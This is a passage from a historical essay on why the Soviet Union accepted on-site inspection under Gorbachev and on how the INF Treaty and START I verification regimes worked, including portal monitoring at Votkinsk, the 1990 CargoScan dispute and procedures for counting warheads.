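The January 1986 plan looks most like an attempt to expose American reluctance. Members of the General Staff wrote it. According to Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, they thought there was almost no chance that Washington would agree, but expected the offer to win propaganda points. With rejection that likely, they could offer inspections with little risk of having to host them. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, recalled that Akhromeyev also reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops.

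This explanation fits later events less well. At Stockholm the Soviet Union accepted obligations that other states used within months. In April 1987 Gorbachev gave way to Shultz on a modern missile, and he did not formally report this to the Politburo until July. If he had wanted only to embarrass the Americans, he would have had no reason to make a concession and keep it from his colleagues.

Fear of the new American missiles in Europe explains more about the 1987 INF Treaty. The United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. In the introduction to *The INF Treaty of 1987*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) write that the Soviet side put the missiles' flight time to its territory at five to eight minutes, while NATO experts calculated 15 to 20. They attribute the gap to Soviet sensors, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. Subtracting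 ten minutes from NATO's figure leaves five to ten, so the two sides may have been describing the same danger. Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple" while preparing for a summit.

Fear of the Pershings helps explain why Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington did, and why much of the Soviet military supported the treaty. But the Pershings had been in place since 1983, and Moscow first responded by walking out of the talks in Geneva. The Stockholm Document did not remove any of them. The fear gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a treaty, and Washington had always asked for inspection as part of one.

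Some writers credit American military pressure in general. Richard Pipes, a historian who had served on Reagan's staff, argued that the hard line of the early 1980s helped push Moscow into retreat. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects this and notes that Gorbachev, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev and the long-serving ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin all denied being intimidated by American strength. All three men had an obvious motive to deny it, so the timing is better evidence. Pressure was greatest from 1981 to 1984, when Soviet policy became more rigid. Savranskaya and Blanton find that by early 1987 Gorbachev's circle had largely stopped fearing SDI as a first-strike weapon. If fear had been driving the concessions, they should have shrunk then, but they grew.

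Economic strain mattered to Gorbachev, who thought the arms race was ruining the country. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made the fullest case that economic decline drove the wider Soviet retreat. Economic decline explains well why a Soviet leader would want to end the arms race, but the economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and the three leaders before Gorbachev had kept inspectors out. The 1987 treaty also would not save much money quickly, because the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and now had to pay to destroy them.

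Scientists had a narrower influence, which Matthew Evangelista traces in his history of contacts between Soviet and Western experts. Yevgeny Velikhov, who had arranged the seismic stations of 1986, and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev doubted SDI would work, and their doubts helped Gorbachev stop worrying about it. In early 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that arms control should move ahead even if it meant dealing with medium-range missiles separately. In her history of SDI, Frances FitzGerald gives his speech much of the credit for the February decision. Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people, and Yakovlev's memorandum supports their view, since its case hardly relied on SDI.

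They themselves put most weight on new ideas about security and on growing trust. Archie Brown and Robert English, whose books on Gorbachev's reforms they cite, also stress ideas and the leader's power to promote people who held them. The clearest evidence is Chernyaev's diary entry for 18 January 1986, in which he wrote that the risk Gorbachev was taking was not really a risk, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Under the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, a leader who believed this could safely allow much more access.

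Gorbachev also changed his mind as he went along. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher told him that Soviet forces in Europe frightened people who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and he repeated her point several times in the Politburo. The reformers did not write the January plan, however, which weakens the argument that new ideas changed Soviet policy. Chernyaev admired Gorbachev's announcement of the plan at the time but later decided it had been mainly military propaganda.

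These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Economic strain and the Pershings gave Moscow reasons to want agreements. Propaganda explains the form of the first offer, and Yakovlev's reading of American politics explains the timing of the February decision. Only the change in Gorbachev's view of the threat explains why he was willing to grant access to Soviet territory in exchange for agreements, and the evidence for that change comes mostly from people who admired him.

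### How far the Soviet military agreed

Some Soviet officers had begun to doubt their war plans long before Gorbachev. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that radiation would kill most troops crossing a nuclear battlefield, and that they could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, though Soviet doctrine called for 150. Party doctrine still required every exercise to end in victory, so these findings stayed inside the General Staff. They gave planners a reason to give up nuclear missiles in Europe, but not to want foreign inspectors.

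Grachev says that Gorbachev "trapped" the military by adopting its own plan. Once Akhromeyev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, the generals could hardly object in principle to abolishing some. At Reykjavik Akhromeyev agreed to remove medium-range missiles, but only as part of the package. When Gorbachev offered a separate deal on those missiles in February, officers worried that he was giving in to Reagan, though at first nobody would openly oppose him.

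The open quarrel was about the Oka missile, or SS-23. The planned treaty would ban missiles with ranges of 500 kilometres or more, and the Soviet Union had tested the Oka only to 400. Shultz insisted on including it, and Gorbachev agreed at a meeting on 14 April 1987, a concession that Sokolov called a "state crime". Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but this time he was invited only to the part after the break, when the subject had moved on to long-range weapons. The next day's press reports made it look as if he had been there throughout.

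In late May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more compliant Dmitry Yazov. Officers who kept raising the issue of the Oka that summer and autumn faced threats of party discipline.

A document from October 1987 weakens the military's case. It lists the real range of a modified version of the missile as up to 600 kilometres, and its drafters advised against telling the Americans. Akhromeyev was scheduled to present the subject to the arms control committee. The Americans had therefore been right to distrust the tested range, and some of the generals who called the concession unnecessary probably knew it.

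These complaints were about giving up a good missile, making unequal cuts and being shut out of the decision. In Savranskaya and Blanton's account, no one objects to the inspectors themselves. This is limited evidence, because the General Staff's archives remain closed and historians rely on memoirs, interviews and party papers. The military had also opposed the seismic stations in 1986. It seems to have tolerated inspectors most readily around weapons it was about to destroy, or at exercises where they could see little, and to have resisted them at sites where secret work would continue.

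### What depended on Gorbachev

Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko governed the same weak economy and had access to the same General Staff studies. The last two also faced the Pershings. None of them accepted inspectors on these terms, so those pressures were not enough by themselves. But all three were old and ill for much of the time, and a healthy leader other than Gorbachev might have reacted differently than they did.

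Another leader could well have wanted a treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton say many of the more progressive Soviet officials and officers shared Gorbachev's wish to stop the arms race, and any general would have been glad to see the Pershings go. A cautious successor to Chernenko might also have accepted something like the Stockholm rules, which risked little. It is much harder to imagine anyone but Gorbachev agreeing to unequal cuts, giving up the Oka or offering inspection almost anywhere, because each required a leader to overrule the people whose job was to guard the secrets.

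Even Gorbachev could not change Soviet policy alone. A Hoover Institution study of the preparations for Reykjavik finds that he and Chernyaev were willing and able to override important institutional interests, but that a Politburo resolution on his negotiating points probably kept him from going beyond those points. He needed colleagues who would vote for his proposals, and he had the power to promote them and to dismiss a defence minister. That power let him change policy quickly, and it would have let a less trusting successor reverse the change just as quickly.

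## The INF Treaty: what each side opened, and what the United States chose to keep closed

Gorbachev could offer wide inspection rights because he could overrule the people who guarded Soviet secrets. American negotiators had to consider that any right they won in the Soviet Union would also belong to Soviet inspectors in the United States and at American bases in Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It opened more than 160 sites to inspectors but did not let them go wherever they liked, largely because Washington had decided against giving Soviet inspectors that right.

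### What Washington asked for in March 1987

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva presented a detailed inspection plan. The US arms control agency described it in a secret history of the talks, *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988). Each side would declare where it kept its missiles and exchange data on them. Inspectors would watch the destruction of missiles, visit declared sites at short notice and monitor some of them continuously. They could also make short-notice visits to "suspect sites", undeclared places where the other side might be hiding missiles. People called this "anytime, anywhere" inspection, though the American plan set a quota on these visits.

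The plan covered sites that the two governments owned or operated. On its face, this favoured the United States, because the Soviet state owned its factories while private companies owned much of the American arms industry.

The National Security Archive (2019) writes that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting the proposal, and Gorbachev offered Shultz very thorough inspection in April. But his Geneva negotiators' draft treaty of 27 April left out visits to suspect sites and the baseline inspections that would check the declared numbers. They also asked for things the Americans had not proposed, including access to American bases in third countries and to private factories working for the government. By June, according to the history that Staples circulated, Soviet officials were claiming in public that their plan was stricter, while their negotiators could not explain key parts of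 it.

Soviet negotiators also resisted two rules that made inspection useful, but they gave way on both. They wanted enough notice to prepare a site, which would have removed the surprise. They also expected inspectors at first only to count the missiles they were shown, while the Americans wanted to look in any building or container large enough to hide one.

The arms control agency prepared this history for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during its review of the treaty, so the agency had a reason to credit American persistence. Still, its account of the drafts is specific enough to be useful. Soviet leaders were offering access in general terms before their negotiators had worked out the details, and each government was asking for the access that would be most damaging for the other to give.

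### Who feared Soviet inspectors

In late August 1987 the United States presented a much narrower plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, the plan called for far fewer inspections and dropped provisions that American officials said Moscow could have used to spy on Western sites unrelated to arms control.

Some hard-liners had seen the original demand for challenge inspections as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty, according to Time magazine. Once it seemed that Moscow might agree, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about what it would mean for Soviet inspectors to use the same rights in America. A Pentagon official said the thought of them in a Martin Marietta missile plant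 "drove our people up the wall".

Defense Secretary Weinberger feared that Moscow would use inspections to "acquire a great deal more of our technology", including technology unrelated to the treaty. Reagan told the Senate that the rules for short-notice visits were also designed to protect "sensitive intelligence and defense facilities" (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*). European governments that hosted American missiles had their own questions about Soviet visits to their territory.

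These sources make clear that officials worried about weapons plants, intelligence sites and private property, but the only individual site they identify is the Martin Marietta plant, which an unnamed official mentioned. The objections of the FBI and the CIA also come from a magazine report rather than from the agencies' own papers.

But the government's own records confirm that Washington limited inspections partly to protect its own sites. According to the history that Staples circulated, it weighed Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" against the benefits of visiting suspect sites, and concluded that something short of "anywhere, anytime" would serve it better. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in a speech that December that giving Soviet inspectors an unlimited right of access was "not in our own interests". The speech is now in a declassified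 CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

This is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security than most of what survives from the Soviet side, because American officials stated the reason themselves. It also shows that the trade-off can constrain even an open society, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory has less to lose from inspections. The United States had demanded inspections for forty years, but it still refused to let inspectors into some places.

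### Why a total ban needs fewer inspections

American officials publicly gave a different reason for the new plan. In March both governments had expected each side to keep 100 medium-range warheads outside Europe, but in July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere. A State Department spokeswoman said that cheating would be much harder once a whole class of missiles and its supporting sites were gone, so fewer inspections would be enough.

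A total ban is easier to verify than an allowance of 100 warheads. The most important Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads, so the allowance would have let Moscow keep 33 SS-20s. An American satellite photograph of one on a road would not have proved a violation, because that missile might have been one of the 33. Analysts would have had to account for all the permitted missiles and show that there was a thirty-fourth. Under a total ban, a single photograph of an SS-20 outside the agreed destruction process would be enough to prove a violation.

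A ban also removes the legal activities that could keep a hidden force in working order. A state allowed to keep 33 missiles can still build replacements, train crews and carry out test flights, and what it learns from those tests applies equally to any missiles it has hidden. Under a ban, every test flight or training exercise is a violation that others may notice.

However, a ban makes a hidden missile easier to recognise, not easier to find. A satellite can't see an SS-20 inside an undeclared warehouse, whether the legal limit is zero or 33. The total ban therefore explains why Washington could do without a continuous count of permitted missiles, but not why it gave up the right to inspect undeclared sites, which the fear of Soviet inspectors does explain. The timing doesn't separate the two reasons, since the new plan came about a month after Gorbachev accepted the ban, but the ban gave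 the administration a respectable way to retreat from a demand it no longer wanted to make.

### The inspection rules

The two governments began by declaring their missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, with locations, technical details, photographs and diagrams of the sites. Moscow delivered its figures in four instalments, the last of them six days before the treaty was signed. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the totals as 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. Each side had to update its figures every six months, give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and report within 48 hours after moving them between sites.

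The inspections followed from the lists:

| Inspection | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Checked the declared numbers at each site |
| Elimination | During the three years of reductions | Watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers |
| Closeout | After a site had given up its missiles | Confirmed that missile activity there had ended |
| Short-notice | During the three years of reductions and ten years afterwards | Checked that missiles had not returned to listed or former sites |
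| Portal monitoring | For at least three years and at most thirteen | Watched what left one missile plant in each country |

For the baseline inspections, teams of ten had 60 days from 1 July 1988 to visit 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, according to Harahan. Richter counts three more on each side. The Soviet sites were in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the American ones were in the United States and the five NATO countries where it had based the missiles: West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Those countries were not parties to the treaty, so Washington and Moscow had to make separate arrangements with them before inspectors could enter.

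For a short-notice inspection, the team landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host had to take the team there within hours. A quota on these visits limited the burden on the host. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, which limited what they could learn. For example, they could return to a former SS-20 base at short notice but could not ask to see a nearby army barracks.

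Escorts from the host country met every team at the airport and stayed with it until it left. The inspectors could bring their own equipment if it was on an agreed list, and they had a form of diplomatic protection. The host could not cancel an inspection once it had begun. Within a site, inspectors could look into any structure or object large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage (a section with its own motor) or a launcher. They could look inside a garage, for example, but not a filing cabinet or a radio set.

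The treaty also made satellites more useful. The Soviet Union kept its SS-25s, long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover, on trucks in garages with sliding roofs. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs at an SS-25 base and move the missiles outside. A history on the Federation of American Scientists' website says the Soviets had six hours to comply and then had to leave the missiles on display for up to six more. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987) that the United States would naturally choose a sunny day with its satellites overhead. American analysts could then check for SS-20s among the SS-25s without sending anyone to the base.

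### A new agency to inspect and to escort

The United States had no organisation to do this work. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, and Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who had been the army's attaché in Moscow, took charge of it two weeks later. He began with about 40 military staff and a few civilians, and had four months before the treaty took effect. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The Soviet Union gave the same task to a new centre in its Defence Ministry, under General Vladimir Medvedev, who had become the chief Soviet negotiator on the treaty in April 1987.

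The agency had two jobs that required almost opposite skills. Its inspectors had to see as much as the treaty allowed at Soviet sites, and its escorts had to keep Soviet inspectors from seeing more than that at American ones. Because espionage was a concern from the start, the director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence.

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to carry out more than 340 inspections between them in its first full year. By comparison, states carried out five in 1987 under the Stockholm rules on military exercises. American and Soviet teams completed more than 200 INF inspections in the summer and autumn of 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the first time, hundreds of officers on both sides had inspected a rival or been inspected by one, and governments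 could find out which of their fears were realistic.

### Destroying 2,692 missiles

The treaty allowed 18 months for destroying the shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. Crews blew up ballistic missiles, burned out their motors or crushed them, and cut up the bodies of cruise missiles. The Soviet Union also wanted to destroy some missiles by launching them. The United States objected at first because launch data could help Soviet engineers keep a hidden missile force reliable. The compromise let each side launch up to 100 missiles in the first six months, with no telemetry except an unencrypted signal for safety on the test range.

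By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The figures differ slightly from the original lists because the two sides updated their data after signing.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Range 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Range 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The difference in warheads was even larger, because each SS-20 carried three. Senate staff estimated that the treaty would remove 1,667 Soviet and 429 American warheads from front-line service.

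The treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads. Before destroying a missile, crews removed the nuclear device and the guidance system, and their government kept both. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's main opponent, complained that Moscow could put the nuclear devices on other missiles. Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Weinberger as defense secretary, replied that this would require redesign and testing, and that destroying the nuclear material was practically impossible. American negotiators had also wanted to avoid having to verify that warheads were destroyed. Inspectors would have needed to examine each warhead closely to check that it was real before it was dismantled, and warhead designs were among the most sensitive secrets either country had.

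### Why a missile plant needed watching

The American plan of August 1987 dropped the earlier idea of stationing inspectors at missile plants. Officials reasoned that if neither side could make the missiles, there would be no production to count. The idea returned in October because of the SS-25.

The Soviet Union assembled SS-20s and SS-25s in the same factory, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Udmurtia, west of the Urals. Both missiles were carried on trucks and launched from them. Shortly before a meeting of foreign ministers in October, Soviet negotiators said that the missiles' first stages were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable", and that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. The SS-25 was also slightly larger. American inspectors therefore had to be sure that a container leaving the plant as an SS-25 did not have an SS-20 inside (The Moscow Times,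 2012).

This is a problem of distinguishability, a term Vaynman and Volpe apply to civilian and military technology. The same difficulty arises when a permitted weapon looks like a forbidden one. Remote sensors could detect a rail car leaving Votkinsk, but not which missile it was carrying.

The sources disagree about who insisted on monitoring the Votkinsk plant. Staples' agency history says that Moscow revived an earlier American idea and offered access to the plant. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in November that they had insisted on inspecting it, and that Soviet negotiators agreed to an exchange of plant inspections only in the last minutes of the talks. One official said the Soviets "thought we were just bluffing" about letting their inspectors into American plants. Both accounts may be right, if Moscow made the offer in October and the two sides then argued until late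 November over what Moscow would get in return.

The Soviets got the right to monitor the gates of a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made stages for the Pershing II. The plant was now making stages for other missiles, which the treaty allowed. The United States had just refused Soviet inspectors access to undeclared sites, partly to protect its missile technology. It accepted them at Magna because they would stay outside the production buildings, and because it wanted access to Votkinsk more than it wanted to keep them away from Magna.

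### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The first American team, led by Colonel Douglas Englund, reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. The same day, 22 Soviet inspectors landed in Salt Lake City, where officials and journalists were waiting. Their leader, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, delayed the start of monitoring until 5 July out of respect for Independence Day.

The Americans at Votkinsk worked on a plot of about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the plant's main exit and beside the railway line and the road. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter to make sure nothing left by another route. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the exit around the clock, always working in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters were present when they measured a vehicle or rail car. Both sides kept an original copy of each monthly report, so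 neither could later dispute what the inspectors had written.

At Magna, Soviet inspectors could examine any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or cargo declared to be longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Anything smaller could pass without a search. As at the missile bases, the size rule limited inspections to what the treaty covered, so no one had to explain what the smaller boxes contained.

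The Soviet inspectors in Utah chose to live on a five-acre site in the suburb of West Jordan, where the American government built them apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court for $1.6 million. The treaty required the inspecting side to pay for its own housing. The Americans at Votkinsk were more confined. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked there from February 1991, wrote that the 30 Americans had to ask a day in advance to leave their compound, that the Soviets often refused, and that escorts went with them on any trip they allowed. These limits protected whatever else there was to see in a town that built missiles, but they did not stop inspectors from counting rail cars.

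### X-raying a missile without revealing its design

The SS-20 and the SS-25 differed in their second stages, which were sealed inside a launch canister, so inspectors could not identify an SS-20 by measuring the outside of a rail car or looking at the first stage. The treaty let the Americans open one end of eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside, and use an imaging machine on every canister of the relevant size.

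The eight openings were useful but limited. Suppose that Votkinsk shipped 50 missiles in a year, that five of them were disguised SS-20s, and that inspectors opened eight canisters at random. The chance of missing all five would be

C(42, 5) / C(50, 5) = 850,668 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.40,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The inspectors would catch at least one about 60% of the time. That might deter a cautious government, but a determined one could take the risk. A machine that examined every canister would close the gap, which helps explain why Washington regarded it as critical.

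The machine was called CargoScan. A cable pulled the rail car slowly through a building where a powerful X-ray source shone through the canister. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CargoScan measured only the length and diameter of the second stage, and only for missiles above a certain length. Those two measurements were enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25.

A full X-ray picture could have revealed far more, such as how Soviet engineers had shaped the solid fuel inside the motor. The SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles, and Votkinsk was still producing it. Experts could also study a stored image for years and learn more than an inspector would remember from a glance at the missile. The two governments therefore had to agree on what the machine would record, what would happen to the recordings, and who would be in the room.

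### The dispute of March 1990

The two sides did not agree on detailed procedures for CargoScan until December 1989, in a long memorandum on how to carry out the treaty. Technicians installed the X-ray source in January, and American experts declared it ready. By then the plant had been under observation for a year and a half without the machine.

In late February, Soviet officials raised new concerns about how the Americans would store data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum, but the Soviets did not accept his answers.

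On 1 March a rail car carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson's inspectors measured the car, and he asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move it into the scanner, so both sides agreed to keep it in a heated building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the matter. On the evening of 9 March plant officials announced they were taking the car away and that more would leave unscanned.

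Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had the scene photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left later that day. Inspectors measured their rail cars by hand, but the Soviets did not let them use the scanner.

Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent technical experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure under the memorandum. By the end of March the machine was scanning Soviet rail cars.

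The account comes from the American side and does not establish whether the Soviet officials were worried about safety, trying to protect the SS-25, or simply delaying. Their complaint about magnetic tape suggests that secrecy was at least part of their motive. The episode fits the Soviet military's earlier resistance to inspectors at sites where secret work would continue.

The dispute also shows why it helps to have more than one way to check. The inspectors had already measured the first missile and could open its canister, so they could still check it without the scanner. The quarrel was about a right that the Soviets had denied, and nobody had to infer from the refusal alone that an SS-20 was inside. The remaining objections concerned tape and operating procedures, so engineers could settle them in a week once ministers had told them to.

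### Could Moscow hide an SS-20?

In his December 1987 speech, Nitze asked whether the treaty guaranteed that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory, and answered "No". Only inspections at any time and place, without a right of refusal, would offer even the hope of a guarantee, and the United States had decided against them.

The CIA's deputy director prepared a statement on monitoring the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee in February 1988. The CIA withheld the statement when it released the file in 2012, so the intelligence agencies' own reasoning remains secret. But the file contains press clippings about a serious disagreement over how many SS-20 missiles existed. The Soviet Union had declared about 650. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600, then raised their figure to 700 after seeing the declaration. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence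 Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200.

One of the clippings, from the *New York City Tribune*, reports that a draft estimate for the whole intelligence community put the number of missiles at 950. It also claims that Carlucci pressed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who refused, to lower his figure. The *Tribune* relied on unnamed officials, and the leak helped the treaty's opponents. If the draft figure was right, Moscow had left out 300 missiles with 900 warheads, more than twice as many warheads as the treaty removed from American front-line forces.

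The estimates differed so widely because satellites could count launchers but not the missiles in storage. American analysts had identified about 400 SS-20 launchers at operational bases. To estimate the number of missiles, they had to guess how many spares the Soviets kept for each launcher, and the Pentagon assumed at least one. The same weakness had allowed both sides to stockpile missiles under the SALT limits on launchers. None of the INF inspections could remove it, because baseline inspections covered only the missiles at declared sites.

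Nitze and other officials still called the treaty verifiable because they applied the standard of military significance. A hidden SS-20 would be of little use unless the Soviets could test it, train crews to fire it and maintain a base for it. Nitze argued that the United States could detect all of these activities. Weinberger, by then out of office, told the Senate that he didn't know whether Moscow had 200 more missiles, but that any such missiles would soon become unreliable without testing.

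This argument gets stronger with time. In 1988 Soviet crews were fully trained and the missiles had been in service for years, so a hidden force might have worked well enough for a while. Ten years later a commander could have had little confidence in it. The ban on launchers helped in the meantime, since a spare missile in a warehouse can't be fired without a launcher.

The critics' strongest objection was that Moscow could aim the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty permitted, at the same European targets as the banned SS-20. Carlucci himself acknowledged this in 1987, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. The treaty therefore did not remove the nuclear threat to Western Europe. But Moscow also had less reason to cheat, because it could legally build and test SS-25s and so had little to gain from hiding ageing SS-20s and risking exposure.

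The treaty also left out missiles belonging to other countries. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had some of the same shorter-range Soviet types, and West Germany had 72 older Pershings. Richter notes that these governments destroyed their missiles voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's inspection system.

In May 1991, Soviet crews at Kapustin Yar destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in front of American inspectors. This confirmed that the Soviet Union had given up the missiles it had declared, but it could not settle the argument between the CIA and the Pentagon over missiles that inspectors had no right to look for.

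## START I: inspecting weapons that both sides meant to keep

On 31 July 1991, two months after Soviet crews destroyed the last SS-20, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). It covered the long-range missiles and bombers that the SALT agreements had limited without inspectors. The INF Treaty had banned its missiles, but START I let each side keep up to 1,600 missiles and bombers, so finding one did not prove a violation and inspectors had to count them. Any missile they examined would go back on duty, aimed at the inspectors' own country, which gave the host a strong reason to hide how the missile worked.

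### The limits

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, the text of the agreement, reduces each side's forces in three stages over seven years, down to these limits:

| Item | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy land-based missiles, within that total | 154 |
| Warheads | 6,000 |
| Warheads on missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |
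| Warheads on heavy missiles | 1,540 |
| Total throw-weight of missiles | 3,600 tonnes |

The limit on heavy missiles cut the 308 Soviet SS-18s by half. At ten warheads each, the remaining 154 would carry 1,540.

As in SALT II, the warhead figures were partly conventions. The two sides agreed on a number for each existing type of missile and recorded it in a shared database. A new type counted as carrying the most warheads it had carried in a test, usually subject to a minimum. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (the load it could lift) divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A missile that could lift 4,000 kilograms and used 300-kilogram warheads counted as having at least five, even if it had been tested with only three. This stopped a state from testing a large missile with a small load and adding warheads later.

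The rules for bombers were looser. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry 20 such missiles. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each, no matter how many bombs they could carry. A side that declared 6,000 warheads might therefore have had many more.

START also let a state remove warheads from some existing missiles and count each of those missiles as carrying the lower number. Test flights could not verify this because the missiles had already flown with more warheads, so inspectors had to look under the nose cone.

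### Twelve kinds of inspection

An official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, lists 12 types of inspection besides permanent monitoring at missile plants. Three of them are exhibitions, where the host displays its weapons for measurement.

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The numbers first declared for each site | Once, in the treaty's first months |
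| Data update | Later changes to those numbers | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections |
| New facility | The numbers at a newly declared site | Within 60 days of notice |
| Suspect-site | Whether a listed plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles | Within the same 15 |
| Warhead | Whether one missile carried too many warheads | 10 a year |
| Post-exercise | Whether mobile missiles had returned to base | Up to 40% of the bases involved |
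| Conversion or elimination | Whether the host had altered or destroyed weapons as agreed | As the work took place |
| Close-out | Whether a site had given up its treaty-limited weapons | Within 60 days of notice |
| Formerly declared site | Whether a closed site had stayed closed | 3 a year |
| Technical exhibition | Whether missiles matched their declared measurements | Once for each type and variant |
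| Distinguishability exhibition | Whether inspectors could tell kinds of bomber and cruise missile apart | Once for each kind |
| Baseline exhibition | Whether converted and training bombers met the agreed standards | Mostly in the treaty's first months |

The three quotas add up to 28 inspections a year, the figure the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives for START. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994 and lasted 15 years, and the quotas began in May 1995. Each side could therefore have made about 400 of these inspections, in addition to the baseline round and the inspections of weapons being destroyed.

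### Counting the warheads on one missile

An annex to the treaty, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, sets out how to count warheads. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and the treaty counts each one as a warhead. For a missile in a silo, the inspection went as follows:

1. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named a missile base. The host had nine hours to take them there. Crews had to leave closed silo doors shut, so they could not remove warheads before the team arrived.
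2. At the base, an escort gave the team leader a diagram of every silo, and the leader chose one in writing. The leader could also send up to four inspectors to a silo that the escort had described as empty. If they found a missile in it, they could count its warheads too.
3. The inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched the door open from a place normally no more than 50 metres away. The escort had to show them that no vehicle entering or leaving the area held a warhead.
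4. The crew could prepare the missile's front section, which carries the warheads, inside the silo or take it to a vehicle or building. If they took it elsewhere, the inspectors first checked that the vehicle or building was empty, then kept the front section's transport in sight. Two inspectors could look into the silo for one minute to confirm that the whole front section was gone.
5. The crew took off the nose cone and put covers over the warheads. They could do this out of sight, but the inspectors had already examined the covers and measured the hard ones. In a building, the inspectors could watch or seal the exits.
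6. The inspectors looked at the front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away and counted. If the escort claimed that an object was not a warhead, the host had to prove it.
7. If the crew had worked out of sight, the inspectors could then search the vehicle or room, and the space under the nose cone, for warheads left behind.

An engineer could have learned a good deal from a bare shell. Its size and shape help show how heavy the warhead is and how fast it falls, and the platform underneath shows how the missile releases it. Under the treaty, inspectors only had to check that there weren't too many warheads, which they could do by counting the covers placed over the shells. If each cover is too small to hold two warheads, the missile can't have more warheads than covers. An empty cover would make the inspectors count one too many, which wouldn't help a side hide extra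 warheads. The inspectors could therefore confirm that a missile had no more than eight warheads, for example, without learning whether it had all eight.

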